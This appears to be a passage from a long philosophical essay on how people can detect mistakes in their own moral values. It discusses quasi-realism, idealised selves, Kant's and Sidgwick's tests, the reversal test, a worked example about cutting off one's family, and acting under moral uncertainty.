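So far, "mistake" has meant roughly what a realist would mean by it. Noncognitivists, who think moral judgements express attitudes, can't explain a mistaken value as one that fails to match the moral facts. Simon Blackburn tries to explain moral error differently, as part of his quasi-realism, which aims to keep ordinary talk of moral truth without the realist's moral facts. On his account, when a woman thinks she might be wrong to value loyalty so highly, she is worrying that she would value it less if her outlook improved, for instance through more information or a better imagination. She would have to endorse the change as an improvement. If a blow to the head made her indifferent to her friends, that wouldn't show she had been wrong to care about them.

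Egan (2007), in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, grants that this accounts for many ordinary worries about being mistaken. He argues that it fails for a person's most fundamental values. Someone could apply his argument to herself as follows:

1. I am mistaken in a value only if some improvement that I endorse would lead me to abandon it.
2. Some of my values may be so basic that no such improvement would lead me to abandon them.
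3. I can't be mistaken in those values.
4. Other people have basic values too, and some of theirs would survive every improvement that they endorse.
5. I reject some of those values, so I think that the people who hold them are mistaken.
6. Other people can therefore be mistaken in their most basic values, but I can't.

The conclusion is absurd, partly because anyone can reach it. Two people with opposite basic values could both go through the argument and each conclude that only the other could be wrong, which is much the same position Locke's zealots were in.

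Blackburn (2009), in *Truth and a Priori Possibility*, denies that quasi-realism commits him to Egan's conclusion. He meant to explain what people are doing when they doubt themselves, not to define error as whatever improvement would remove. It is true, and harmless, that if no improvement would ever lead me to abandon a value, I will go on thinking that it is right. This is easy to confuse with the claim that the value would then *be* right. Egan's conclusion depends on that second claim, which a noncognitivist can reject just as anyone else can. Blackburn thinks it would be smug to exempt oneself from the faults that lead other people astray. One such fault can be a person's idea of what counts as an improvement. Himmler, for example, might have counted any loss of pity as an improvement.

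Philosophers still dispute whether Blackburn can explain one remaining kind of doubt. Suppose the woman is certain she would still value loyalty after every possible improvement, yet thinks she might be wrong. On Blackburn's account she can't be worrying about moral facts, and she has ruled out the worry that an improvement would change her mind. Sebastian Köhler argued in 2015 that Egan's challenge still applies here. The same year, Michael Ridge answered that Egan's argument confuses what *would* lead a person to abandon a value with what *could*, and that people can consistently call a belief stable and admit it may be mistaken. Graham Bex-Priestley argued in 2018 that neither Blackburn nor Ridge succeeds.

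*Gibbardian Humility* (2014) tries to weaken the objection by asking what is wrong with being smug and what part the opposite virtue plays in moral life. This doesn't solve the theoretical puzzle, but it seems promising as practical advice, because someone can listen to her critics without a theory of what it would mean for her deepest values to be wrong.

Egan and Blackburn agree that it would be absurd to conclude that a value must be right because its owner could never be talked out of it. They disagree about whether noncognitivism can avoid that conclusion.

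### Choosing an idealised self

Perhaps the man's reflection falls short only because of his own limits, such as a poor memory and many friends to please. He might then ask what he would value if he knew everything and could think as long as he liked. On one account of what "right" means, the answer would settle whether his values are right. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had taken something like that account as his best guess, but in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) he explains why he came to doubt that it could provide the authoritative standard people want from it.

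He begins with cases that the account handles well, in which an idealised self would correct the person. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot without feelings. Betty is passionate about a cause, but would lose interest if she realised that she only wanted to impress a friend. Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, although he would donate the money to prevent malaria if he vividly imagined the lives it would save.

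Carlsmith points out that only Alfred's mistake is simple. Alfred wants a conscious animal to be happy, but there isn't one. To correct Denny, someone has to make a value judgment, probably the right one, that what he feels while imagining the children should count for more than what he feels while imagining the piano.

The more idealized a version of oneself is, the harder it is to know whether to trust it. A being with full information about the universe would need an enormous mind, so Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, for reasons the present Carlsmith couldn't understand, and warns that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he became galaxy Joe, but that doesn't show galaxy Joe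 is right, since brainwashed people also agree with whoever brainwashed them.

A smaller example raises the same difficulty. Suppose a novel turns most of its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. If her idealised self has read it, then by that standard she is mistaken to be an altruist now. If not, someone must explain why a self with full information would not have read it. She could say that the book would corrupt her, but she would be relying on the altruism in question.

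Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing between procedures, and finds problems with all of them.

The first option is to define the ideal self as the one with full information. But the man could know everything about his friends and the people he deceived and still be torn between loyalty and honesty. He might also reach different conclusions depending on the order in which he learned the facts.

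Another way is to use whatever procedure the person already favours. But people are often as unsure about procedures as they are about values, and some favour procedures that would stop them from learning much. The man might want to settle the matter by consulting old friends, who all have reason to be grateful for his lies. If the procedure he favours determines which of his values are mistaken, he has no way to tell whether the procedure itself is a mistake.

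The remaining way to choose a procedure is to use the one that the idealised self would favour. This is circular, like choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. Almost any procedure could also pass this test. Someone brainwashed into wanting only to make paperclips would approve of the brainwashing, because it led to more paperclips.

Carlsmith concludes that imaginary selves are better treated as advisers, whom people can trust more or less as they choose. A friend of his was distressed to think that his own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith says the friend would be free to reject such a self. On this view, the mother who runs her grown son's life would be equally free to ignore her wiser selves, even if she learned that every one of them would leave him alone. A realist would say that she was wrong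 and was ignoring good advice.

The idealised selves may still agree about a good deal. Carlsmith thinks none of his remotely plausible ones would want to torture cats, however much they differed otherwise, so it would be a mistake for him to devote his life to it. We can reasonably trust a conclusion more when very different procedures would lead to it. But this agreement only shows where a particular person's values lead, and the coherent Caligula's idealised selves might all agree too.

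### Values with no settled answer

If different procedures give different answers, the man may wonder which answer was really his. The researcher Lukas Gloor thinks that sometimes none of them was. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, he calls a person's values under-defined when even all the facts about their beliefs and psychology would not single out one set of values as theirs. This could happen because they would remain undecided after any amount of reflection, or because small changes in how they reflected would make them confident of different things on different occasions.

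Gloor shows how easily the second could happen by describing nearly perfect conditions for thinking. A person has a mansion by a lake, unlimited time, and a superintelligent AI adviser who can arrange simulated conversations or let copies of the person live other lives. The person still has to decide whether to bring company, which arguments to hear first, and whether to let the adviser alter their mind. Any of these choices could affect the result, as could the adviser's wording or the comfort of the surroundings. For example, some people devote their lives to relieving poverty because the extent of it makes them desperate, and they might never feel that way in a comfortable place where the outside world is on pause.

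Suppose the man would confidently put loyalty first if he began by talking to his friends, and would just as confidently put honesty first if he began with the people he deceived. On Gloor's view, he may have no ranking for introspection to discover. That differs from having a ranking he can't find, though he would probably feel equally uncertain either way.

Gloor thinks people can form a moral conviction while accepting that other careful thinkers would reasonably form a different one, and compares this to athletic fitness. Someone may grow up wanting to be as fit as possible, then discover that the ideal body for a marathon is different from the ideal body for a sprint. She can train wholeheartedly for the marathon without thinking that sprinters have misunderstood fitness.

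Gloor doesn't think under-defined values are always a problem. They may make no difference to what a person does, and some people are content to leave questions open. They become a problem when someone leaves them undefined because of a false assumption, for example by avoiding convictions in the hope that careful study will eventually reveal the one true morality. If there is no such morality, they could wait forever. Gloor also warns against forming convictions too early, since intelligent and decent people have often failed to notice serious wrongs around them. Open-minded reflection is the better course for anyone who still has a poor grasp of the possible views.

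Much of this depends on Gloor's view that there are probably no moral facts independent of what people think. Given the same evidence, a realist would say that if the man's answer depends on whom he happens to talk to first, his reflection is unreliable on this question, and one of his two confident answers may be false. He can't find out by looking inward whether Gloor or the realist is right, but it affects how he can defend a decision to put loyalty first. He has settled an open question if Gloor is right, but only guessed at the answer if the realist is.

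### Using one's own judgement to check itself

All these methods require people to use their own judgement to assess their values. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, sees little alternative, because nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts. Even people who defer to a priest, a philosopher or an idealised self have to judge whom to ask. Locke ran into the same problem when he demanded an outside check on every conviction. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their beliefs to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, who can replace any plank but need others to stand on while they do it.

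This is circular, but so are many useful checks. A woman who suspects that the vision in her left eye is blurred can cover each eye in turn and compare what she sees. She is using her eyesight to test her eyesight, but she can still discover a fault because the two views might differ. The check would be useless if it could not reveal a fault, as Roger's cannot when he judges his upbringing by the opinions it gave him.

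A circular check can go against a person by revealing a contradiction. Carlsmith's example is Giovanni, who believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. These beliefs can't all be true, so Giovanni can be certain that he has made at least one mistake, even though he has relied only on his own opinions.

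He can also work out that he has been too confident. At most two of the three claims are true, so the probabilities he gives them can't add up to more than two. If he was 90% sure of each, his probabilities added up to 2.7, and he has to lower them until they average no more than about 67%. He can still be nearly certain of one claim if he lowers his confidence in the others enough.

Giovanni can't tell from the contradiction alone which claim to drop. According to Carlsmith, he would give up the third, which conveniently lets him keep buying suits. Someone else might decide that the drowning child doesn't matter either. A person can therefore learn through reflection that one of his beliefs is mistaken and still give up a different one that was right.

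Two values can conflict without either being mistaken. The man who cares about both loyalty and honesty will sometimes have to disappoint someone, but that doesn't show he should stop caring about either. He has made a mistake only if he believes things about them that can't all be true, as when he thought he could lie whenever a friend needed it and also that he mustn't let the cashier take the blame.

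A circular check can also reveal that a value depends on a false factual belief. Suppose Roger condemns interracial marriages partly because his neighbours told him that the children of such couples grow up miserable. He can find out whether that is true without deciding anything about morality. If he learns that it's false and his disapproval fades, he has corrected a value by learning a fact. If he still disapproves as strongly as before, his disapproval didn't depend on the claim about the children, and he will need something other than facts about them to correct it.

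A truly basic value doesn't depend on any factual belief, so it may be impossible to correct in this way. But people can be wrong about which of their values are basic. The mother says that keeping her son under her direction matters to her for its own sake. Perhaps she has believed for so long that he would fall apart without her that she no longer notices the belief. If he moved abroad and did well, she might be surprised to find that she no longer wanted to direct him.

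Carlsmith describes human values as a jumbled, interconnected mess. This makes it harder to work out what an idealised self would value, but it also gives ordinary people a chance of correction that the coherent Caligula lacks, because most people who hold a terrible value also care about something that conflicts with it. Himmler may have been an exception. Bennett thought he felt sympathy for his victims, which could have led him to question his principles if he had been willing to take it seriously. But if he felt none, further reflection might only have made him more consistent.

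## Which tests help tell conviction from confusion?

When people check a value by thinking it over, they often rely on the same judgement that gave them the value. Philosophers and psychologists have suggested tests that draw on something else, such as another person's reasoning, the prospect of a loss, or one's own opinion a month later. None of these tests can prove that a value is right, but some can show that the reasons for it are weaker than they seemed.

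### Kant on conviction and persuasion

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant distinguishes conviction from persuasion. In conviction, a person's grounds for holding something true are good enough for anyone who can reason. In persuasion, the grounds lie only in "the special character of the subject", but the person mistakes them for facts about the matter itself. Suppose a baker thinks it is wrong to sell stale bread as fresh because customers rely on what he tells them. Anyone can assess that reason. If he thinks so only because a rival he hates does it, and he mistakes his hatred for moral insight, he is merely persuaded.

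Kant holds that people can't tell persuasion from conviction by examining their own state of mind. He recommends that they explain their grounds to others and see whether others find them convincing too. Because people differ in character, their agreement suggests that the grounds lie in the thing they are all judging. A ground such as "It's wrong because Hodge does it" fails this test because it won't convince anyone who has no quarrel with Hodge.

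Kant says that this test can expose persuasion but can't produce conviction. The whole town may have quarrelled with Hodge, just as Roger's neighbours share the disgust that makes him condemn interracial marriage. The test can also cast doubt on a sound judgment. A slave-owner who rejects an argument against slavery gives us little reason to doubt the argument, and Huckleberry Finn could not have explained to anyone why he protected Jim. Kant wants grounds that hold for all human reason, but any actual audience is a small sample of people, so it helps to choose listeners who differ from oneself and from each other.

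Kant also describes how a person can expose his own persuasion without an audience. If the baker can fully explain his opinion by his hatred of Hodge, without mentioning stale bread, he has found the cause that he mistook for a reason. Kant adds that such an illusion may keep some of its influence after a person recognizes it, as with Nick's dread of spilled salt.

In *Kant on Conviction and Persuasion*, Gava reads persuasion as a mistake about how good one's grounds are, and argues that people can make it about tentative opinions as well as firm ones. For example, someone might find seven reasons for a view and two against it, and conclude that it is probably right, without knowing how much evidence would settle the matter or how much she hasn't seen.

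### What a bet can measure

Kant suggests betting as a test of how firmly someone believes what they say. A man may talk as if he couldn't be wrong, and happily bet one ducat, a gold coin, that he is right. If asked to bet ten, he notices for the first time that he might be mistaken. If he imagines staking the happiness of his whole life, he becomes very hesitant.

Merle (2025) explains in *Kant's wager* that if people who firmly believe a claim will bet on it, then someone who refuses to bet doesn't firmly believe it. Merle adds that accepting the bet doesn't prove belief, since the person may only be showing off.

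Refusing to bet on a belief is weaker evidence of doubt than it seems. Someone who is 70% sure would gain four ducats on average from an even bet of ten ducats, but might still refuse if losing would mean going hungry. Betting also measures only how firm a belief is, so the zealots Locke described, who were equally sure of contradictory things, would all have staked a great deal.

Another difficulty is that nobody could say who had won a bet about values. Kant would bet everything he had that there is life on another planet if experience could settle the question, but it is hard to imagine an experience that would settle whether loyalty matters more than honesty. People can still bet on the factual claims that support their values. The mother who runs her grown son's life could ask herself how much she would bet that he would be in debt within a year if she stopped.

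Kant's two tests, betting on a view and communicating it to others, can give different results. He says that nothing could shake his belief in God, but that he should say "I am morally certain" and not "It is morally certain", because his certainty rests on his own moral feeling. In *Kant's Two Touchstones for Conviction* (2013), Joseph Trullinger finds Kant ambiguous about whether people can communicate such a faith. Merle, who reports that Trullinger sees a tension between the two tests, denies that there is one. Whoever is right about Kant, someone who would bet heavily on a view but can't explain it to people of a different temperament has learned only that he holds it firmly. Kant would let him keep a merely private persuasion but not impose it on others.

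### Sidgwick's four conditions

In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick asks when people should trust a moral claim that seems self-evident. He gives four conditions and thinks a claim that fully met them would be as certain as any claim can be.

1. *Its terms are clear and precise.* "Family comes first" sounds undeniable until someone asks whether family includes a stepfather one hasn't seen for ten years, and what exactly it comes before.
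2. *It still seems self-evident after careful reflection.* Sidgwick warns that people mistake strong feelings for moral insight, and also opinions they have heard so often that they no longer question them.
3. *It is consistent with other claims that seem self-evident.* If two such claims conflict, at least one needs qualifying, and the qualified version may no longer seem self-evident.
4. *Nobody who is equally likely to be right denies it.* If someone does, Sidgwick thinks that comparing the two judgements should leave a person neutral for the time being, much as conciliatory views of disagreement require.

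Sidgwick uses etiquette to show why reflection is necessary. People often see what is polite as clearly as they see what is right, and feel no need for a reason. They realise only after some thought that custom is the final authority on politeness. People easily notice that other people's moral rules, even those of others in their own country and time, are partly matters of custom too. Sidgwick concludes that they should suspect the same of their own moral rules.

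He reviewed the moral rules that most people accept and found that they generally fail his conditions. Nearly everyone agrees with a rule while it is vague, but once someone makes it precise, people start to disagree, or it needs so many exceptions that it no longer seems obvious.

Failing Sidgwick's conditions isn't enough reason to give up a value, because he wanted moral claims to be as definite as those of a science. A woman can reasonably believe she owes her sister something without being able to say how much. A bad value can also meet most of the conditions, as the coherent Caligula's love of torture meets the first three. Only other people's disagreement counts against it, and he may not think they are as likely to be right as he is.

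### Tests for ordinary decisions

Some simpler tests suit everyday moral decisions, and each can reveal a recognisable mistake.

| What to do | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| State your main reason, and ask whether you would change your mind if someone refuted it. | The stated reason isn't the real one. | You may have other good reasons, or one you can't put into words. |
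| Swap the parties, so that you are on the receiving end. | You are favouring yourself or your friends. | The parties may differ in ways that matter, as a parent and a small child do. A fanatic may accept the swap. |
| If you oppose a change, consider the opposite change (the reversal test). | You prefer whatever you are used to. | Things may really be best as they are, or changing them may be too costly or risky. |
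| Come back to the question in a different mood. | You have mistaken anger, elation or tiredness for a reason. | A mood can last for months, and depression can hide a real concern. |
| Compare what you say you value with what you have chosen in the past. | You profess a value that you don't act on. | You may have changed for the better, or had little choice at the time. |
| Ask critics who know the subject. | You have missed a fact or an argument. | The critics may share your mistake, or gain something if you change your mind. |

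A man who has lied for his friends for twenty years might say he does it because they would do the same for him. If he would keep lying for them after learning that they wouldn't, reciprocity was not his main reason. People often predict their own behaviour badly, so he may learn more by remembering how he treated a friend who did refuse to lie for him. If he kept lying for that friend and found a new reason to do so, he should be suspicious of the new reason too.

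To swap the parties, he would imagine one of his own employees lying to him to protect a friend. He might feel wronged, and would then have to explain why the people he deceives have less right to complain.

### The reversal test

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a way to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. Many people think that raising human intelligence would do more harm than good, even by a medically safe method. Most of them would presumably say the same about lowering it. They must then believe that human intelligence is already at about the right level. This would be a surprising coincidence, because intelligence could take a wide range of values, and at most of them a small change in one direction or the other would improve matters. Anyone who opposes both changes should therefore be able to explain why the current level is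 about right. If they can't, Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias.

There is good evidence that people often prefer whatever they already have. Bostrom and Ord cite a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with more reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had, and only 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58.3% preferred what they had, and 5.8% preferred the more reliable service.

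Sometimes the explanation is good. Natural selection has probably given people hearts of about the right size for their bodies. The United States may be right to keep its old units, even if the metric system is better, because switching would be expensive. A change might also risk a large loss for a small gain. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlook another way to meet their demand for an explanation, and that their test is useful in fewer situations than they think.

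To account for the drawbacks of change itself, Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test. They imagine a poison in the water supply that would make everyone slightly less intelligent, and a safe treatment that would permanently make up the loss. People should surely take the treatment. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than before. It would be absurd to put poison back in the water to prevent this. If so, it is hard to see why the treatment would have been a bad idea if there had never been any poison.

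According to an entry on the EA Forum, an online discussion site, people can use the test beyond intelligence, for any decision about whether to move away from the status quo along a continuous scale. For example, if someone gives 2% of her income to charity and thinks both 1% and 3% would be worse, she may just be used to 2%. But the test can't reveal the opposite bias, a preference for whatever is new.

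### When reasons and arguments mislead

Many of these tests require people to put their reasons into words, which can distort their opinions. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993), students evaluated some posters and chose one to take home. According to Mind Hacks' *When giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013), the posters were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous pictures of animals. Half the students explained why they liked or disliked the posters. The other half explained why they had chosen their degree subject, and 95% of them took a painting. Students who had explained their opinions of the posters were more likely to choose a humorous one, and they were less satisfied with their choice three weeks later.

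Wilson and colleagues think that when people look for reasons, they focus on features that are easy to put into words and sound plausible. Most people would find it easier to say why a caption is funny than why they like Monet's water lilies.

In *Thinking too much*, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler compared students' preferences for jams and college courses with expert opinion. Students who analysed why they liked or disliked the jams agreed less with the experts than students who didn't. In the study of courses, which involved 243 students, analysing reasons and evaluating every feature of every course both moved choices away from expert opinion. Evaluating every feature can make the options seem more alike.

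These experiments were about taste, and a person can be satisfied with a bad value. But the same effect could easily occur with values, because people can list arguments for a political cause more easily than they can say what a brother means to them. A sensible precaution is to write down a judgement before looking for reasons. If the judgement changes, the next question is whether the new reasons are better or only easier to express.

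Arguments from other people require a different precaution. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric history of the ancient world and finding it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He finally changed his mind after reading other cranks whose theories were almost as convincing but contradicted each other. He concluded that if false arguments in a field sound as convincing to him as true ones, being convinced by an argument is no evidence that it is true, and he should keep the opinion he had before.

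Even an argument that provides some evidence can leave a strange conclusion unlikely. Suppose a woman thinks a claim has a 2% chance of being true. Suppose also that she would find the argument for it convincing 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. After hearing a convincing argument, she should still give the claim only about a 6% chance. (These figures are invented.)

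Alexander still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, apart from notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He also admits that only people who take strange arguments seriously can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. This is a serious drawback of dismissing strange arguments about values, because what sounds strange depends on where one grew up. The case against slavery must have sounded strange to many people who grew up with slaves in the house.

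### Testing a decision to cut off one's family

Suppose a student named Nora joins a campaign against factory farming. The organiser of her group argues that anyone who stays on good terms with people who buy meat is condoning cruelty. Nora's parents and brother buy meat, so she plans to tell them that she will never see them again. She is convinced that factory farming is a grave wrong and that it obliges her to cut off her family. She should test these beliefs separately, because she could be right about the first and wrong about the second.

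She begins with Kant's test and explains her reasons to two friends outside the group. Both accept that factory farming is cruel, but neither can see how refusing to speak to her parents would help the animals. They may be missing something, or they may just dislike family quarrels, but she has learned which part of her reasoning they don't accept.

Nora can't bet on whether her duty is real, but she can bet on the organiser's frequent prediction that most families give up meat within a year of losing a child to the cause. She would bet $10 on it but not $500, even though she can afford to lose $500, so she apparently believes it less firmly than she has been saying. Her willingness to risk her relationship with her parents shows how determined she is, but it doesn't show whether she is right.

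She then applies Sidgwick's conditions to the principle that people should have nothing to do with anyone who supports cruelty. When she tries to make it precise, she finds that it covers her landlord, her doctor and most of her teachers, and she has no intention of avoiding them. On reflection, she realises she has heard the word "condoning" at every weekly meeting and never asked what it means. The principle also conflicts with her belief that people deserve a chance to change their minds before anyone punishes them. Finally, experienced campaigners outside the group, who know far more about farming than she does, reject it.

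Nora says she is leaving to change her parents' minds. When she asks herself whether she would stay if she knew that leaving wouldn't change them, she finds she would still want to go, because she can't bear to watch them eat meat. That may be a good reason to avoid family dinners, but it doesn't give her much reason to stop phoning them.

To swap the parties, she imagines that her brother has joined a strict church and refuses to see her because she lives with her boyfriend. She would think this cruel. She can reply that animals suffer on farms while her living arrangements hurt nobody. This is a real difference, but it mainly supports her view of farming. She would still have to explain why her brother should keep talking to someone he thinks is doing wrong if she doesn't have to.

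The reversal test reveals little about Nora's choice, because it checks for bias toward the status quo and she wants less contact. Her parents could use it on themselves if they think both more and fewer visits would be worse. Bostrom and Ord also warn that the test is less conclusive about very large changes, such as breaking off all contact. Nora might learn more by imagining that a job abroad had already kept her from her family for a year. If she would then want to write to them, she values the contact more than her plan suggests.

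Suppose a woman planned to leave her family on the night she watched a film shot inside a slaughterhouse. Three weeks later, after a holiday, she is still horrified by how the animals live, but leaving now seems harsh. The film may have made her angry enough to see her parents as enemies. It may also have made the animals' suffering vivid, and the holiday may have let her forget how vivid it was, so she shouldn't assume that she judges better when she is calm.

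Her past choices show that she cares about her family. She has phoned her brother every week for years, and she once drove all night when her father was ill. She was still eating chicken a year ago, but that doesn't show that her concern for animals is shallow, since anyone who had sincerely changed their mind would have a similar record.

Finally, Nora talks to a woman who left the group last year, and to a man who has campaigned against factory farming for twenty years and still visits his parents. The woman says she knows of no family that gave up meat after a member left. Both say the organiser encourages new members to drop their old friends as well. Nora hadn't thought to ask about this, and it gives her a reason, independent of her feelings about her parents, to doubt his argument.

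Her belief that factory farming is gravely wrong has held up well under these tests, but her belief that she must leave her family has not. If her father had been violent, she might well have had a good reason to leave, and different facts would have come up when she explained herself to her friends.

### Why independent checks count for more

Nora had asked five members of the group about her plan before she talked to any outsiders, and all five approved. She found this very reassuring, but how much it should have reassured her depends on whether their opinions were independent.

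Suppose a right view passes each test 90% of the time and a wrong view 50% of the time. Out of 100 right views and 100 wrong ones, 90 right and 50 wrong ones would pass the first test, so a view that started with even odds of being right is 64% likely to be right after passing. If a second, independent test is applied to those 140 views, 81 right and 25 wrong ones would pass, and the probability rises to 76%.

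The second test is independent of the first if, once we know whether a view is right, its result on the first doesn't change its chance of passing the second. The five members aren't independent tests, because they all learned the argument from the same organiser at the same meetings. If he is mistaken, they are probably all mistaken in the same way. In the extreme case, each only repeats what he taught them, so their agreement counts as only one pass and the probability stays at 64% however many of them Nora asks.

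Many real tests are partly independent. Nora relies on the same memory and sympathies when she swaps the parties and when she considers whether she would change her mind. Suppose that, as a result, a wrong view that has passed one test passes the other 80% of the time, while a right view still passes 90% of the time. Then 81 right and 40 wrong views pass both, and the second pass raises the probability that a view is right only from 64% to 67%.

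A failure is stronger evidence than a pass, just as a confident person's rare doubts can be better evidence than her certainty. With the same figures, a view that started with even odds and failed one test is only about 17% likely to be right. But someone who applied nine independent tests and gave up every view that failed any of them would lose most of their right views too, because only about 39% of right views would pass all nine.

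The former member and the veteran campaigner were useful to Nora largely because neither got their opinions from the organiser. If they had told her to leave her family, their advice would have been much better evidence that she should than the five members' approval.

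## How firmly can one act on values that might be wrong?

Even after tests like Nora's, most people still have some doubt about their values and have to decide what to do. They don't always act firmly on the values they are sure of and tentatively on the rest. A widow may be only fairly sure that promises to the dead count for anything, and still visit her husband's brother every Sunday for twenty years because she promised her husband she would. Her neighbour may be certain that he ought to give more to charity and never do it.

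The widow has made a commitment. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Gary Chartier defines a commitment as a choice that a person treats as "not to be simply altered at will". She can keep to such a choice while her confidence rises and falls.

Confidence also differs from robustness, which is how well an opinion would survive new information. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe someone whose strong moral opinions change with the newspaper she reads. She may be very confident each day, but it would be unwise of her to choose a career based on one day's opinion.

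### Weighing moral views by their probability

MacAskill and colleagues ask how people should act when they know the relevant facts but don't know which moral view is right. They call this moral uncertainty. Their basic rule is to estimate how good or bad an option would be if each view were true, multiply each estimate by one's confidence in that view, and add the results:

expected worth = (confidence in view 1 × worth on view 1) + (confidence in view 2 × worth on view 2) + …

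One should then choose the option with the highest total, which they call its expected choiceworthiness.

Suppose the man who has lied for his friends for twenty years has a friend who secretly sold her late mother's ring. Her brother wants to know where it is, and she asks the man to say that a burglar took it. The man is 80% confident that loyalty comes first, in which case the lie would be worth 10 units because it would spare her a family quarrel. But he thinks there is a 20% chance that honesty comes first, in which case deceiving her grieving brother would be a serious wrong, worth −100. He could refuse, which we can count as 0 on both views. Or he could put her off for a week, causing worry worth −2, and lie only if he learned that it was right.

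| Option | If loyalty comes first (80%) | If honesty comes first (20%) | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie now | +10 | −100 | 8 − 20 = −12 |
| Refuse now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, learn the truth, and lie only if it is right | +8 | −2 | 6.4 − 0.4 = +6 |

He should therefore not lie today, even though he thinks that lying is probably right.

Nobody can expect to learn the truth about loyalty and honesty in a week. Suppose that talking to people he has deceived would lead him to the right answer 90% of the time. He would then lie rightly in 72% of cases and wrongly in 2%, and waiting would be worth 7.2 − 2 − 2 = 3.2 units. If the conversations led him to the right answer only 75% of the time, waiting would be worth −1, and he would do better to refuse at once. If his values are under-defined, so that no amount of reflection would settle how he ranks them, there may be no right answer for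 him to find.

MacAskill and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the head of an imaginary foundation with $10 million to give away. She is 99% sure that getting hens out of cages has no value, but if she is wrong, it would do far more good than her usual grants for malaria nets. On their figures, she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million to find out for certain. If she could consult only the majority opinion of philosophers, and thought it right 90% of the time, that would be worth about $2.3 million. If she thought it right only 70% of the time, it would be worth nothing, because she would buy the nets whatever the philosophers said. MacAskill and colleagues made up her confidence levels, but they are probably right that charities spend very little on questions of this kind.

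A simpler rule is to follow whichever moral view seems most likely. The man would then lie, however terrible the lie might turn out to be. The rule's answer also depends on how one counts the views. Suppose Sophie is 60% confident in utilitarianism, which requires her to kill one person to save ten, and 40% confident in a view that forbids it. Under this rule, she should kill. She then notices that utilitarianism has two slightly different versions, and gives each a 30% chance. The view that forbids killing is now the most likely one, so under the same rule she should not kill, although she has learned nothing about whether killing is wrong.

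The best option may even be wrong on every view a person is considering. Susan, a doctor in another of their examples, can give a drug to a human patient, give it to a chimpanzee, or split it between them. She is evenly divided over whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters. She should split the drug, because that is only slightly wrong on both views, while each of the other options is extremely wrong on one of them.

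People can also have good reason to act on a view they think is probably false. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that well-off people who don't give to fight extreme poverty act as wrongly as someone who walks past a drowning child. MacAskill and colleagues estimate that someone who gives his argument a 10% chance of being right should donate $3,200, roughly the cost of saving a child's life at the time, while someone who gives it less than a 1% chance may keep the money. They call this calculation very rough.

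### Missing scales and enormous stakes

The man's calculation assumes that a unit of worth means the same thing on both moral views. Suppose the honesty view's units were a hundredth of the size he assumed. The lie would then lose only 1 unit if honesty came first, so its expected worth would be 8 − 0.2 = 7.8, and he should tell it. Critics say that nothing could determine which size is correct. Multiplying all of a theory's numbers by a hundred doesn't change how it ranks options and gambles, so the ranking can't show how its units compare with another theory's.

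MacAskill and colleagues reply that people make such comparisons all the time. We can sensibly say that James considers extramarital sex a minor wrong while Jane considers it an abomination. If two views differ only on whether animals have rights, killing an animal also seems clearly much worse on one view than on the other. Where no comparison is available, they recommend rescaling the views so that their scores are equally spread out, which gives each view equal influence. This seems fair as a voting rule, but a theory on which hardly anything matters could then have as much influence as one on which a great deal does. The man may not need to rescale, because he cares about both values. He can ask himself how many family quarrels he would let a friend go through to avoid deceiving one grieving brother.

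Very small probabilities cause a different problem. Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that does slight harm. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism, which favours the lie, but gives a 1% chance to a view on which lying is wrong whatever the consequences. If he counts that wrong as infinitely bad, multiplying it by 1% leaves it infinitely bad, so he must let ten people die. But he should also allow some tiny chance that letting them die is infinitely wrong, and then the sum is undefined.

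MacAskill and colleagues mainly respond that uncertainty about ordinary facts raises the same difficulty, which they know of no wholly satisfactory way to resolve. For instance, there is some chance that an infinitely good heaven admits only churchgoers. They also suggest that an absolute ban on lying may only rank options, without assigning them amounts of value. The first response defends their rule against rivals that have the same trouble, but it doesn't help Doug. Finite numbers can produce similar results, since a 0.1% chance of losing 100,000 units outweighs a 99.9% chance of gaining 50. Someone who follows the rule mechanically could be controlled by whoever describes the largest catastrophe. The rule seems most useful when a person takes each view seriously and can roughly estimate how much it puts at stake. It is a poor reason for drastic action when the total depends on whether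 a probability is one in a thousand or one in a million, because hardly anyone can tell the two apart.

### Committing oneself without being certain

A person who reconsidered their commitments every morning would find it hard to finish anything that takes years. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a kind of commitment without certainty that she calls faith, which can be in a friend or a car as well as in God. In *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, Buchak (2012) says that someone acts on faith if they take a risk on a claim and prefer to commit themselves before seeing more evidence. For example, Ann and Erin are both 90% sure that Dan can keep a secret. Ann shows faith in Dan by telling him her secret without checking further. Erin also tells him hers, but she doesn't show faith in him because she asks somebody else about him first.

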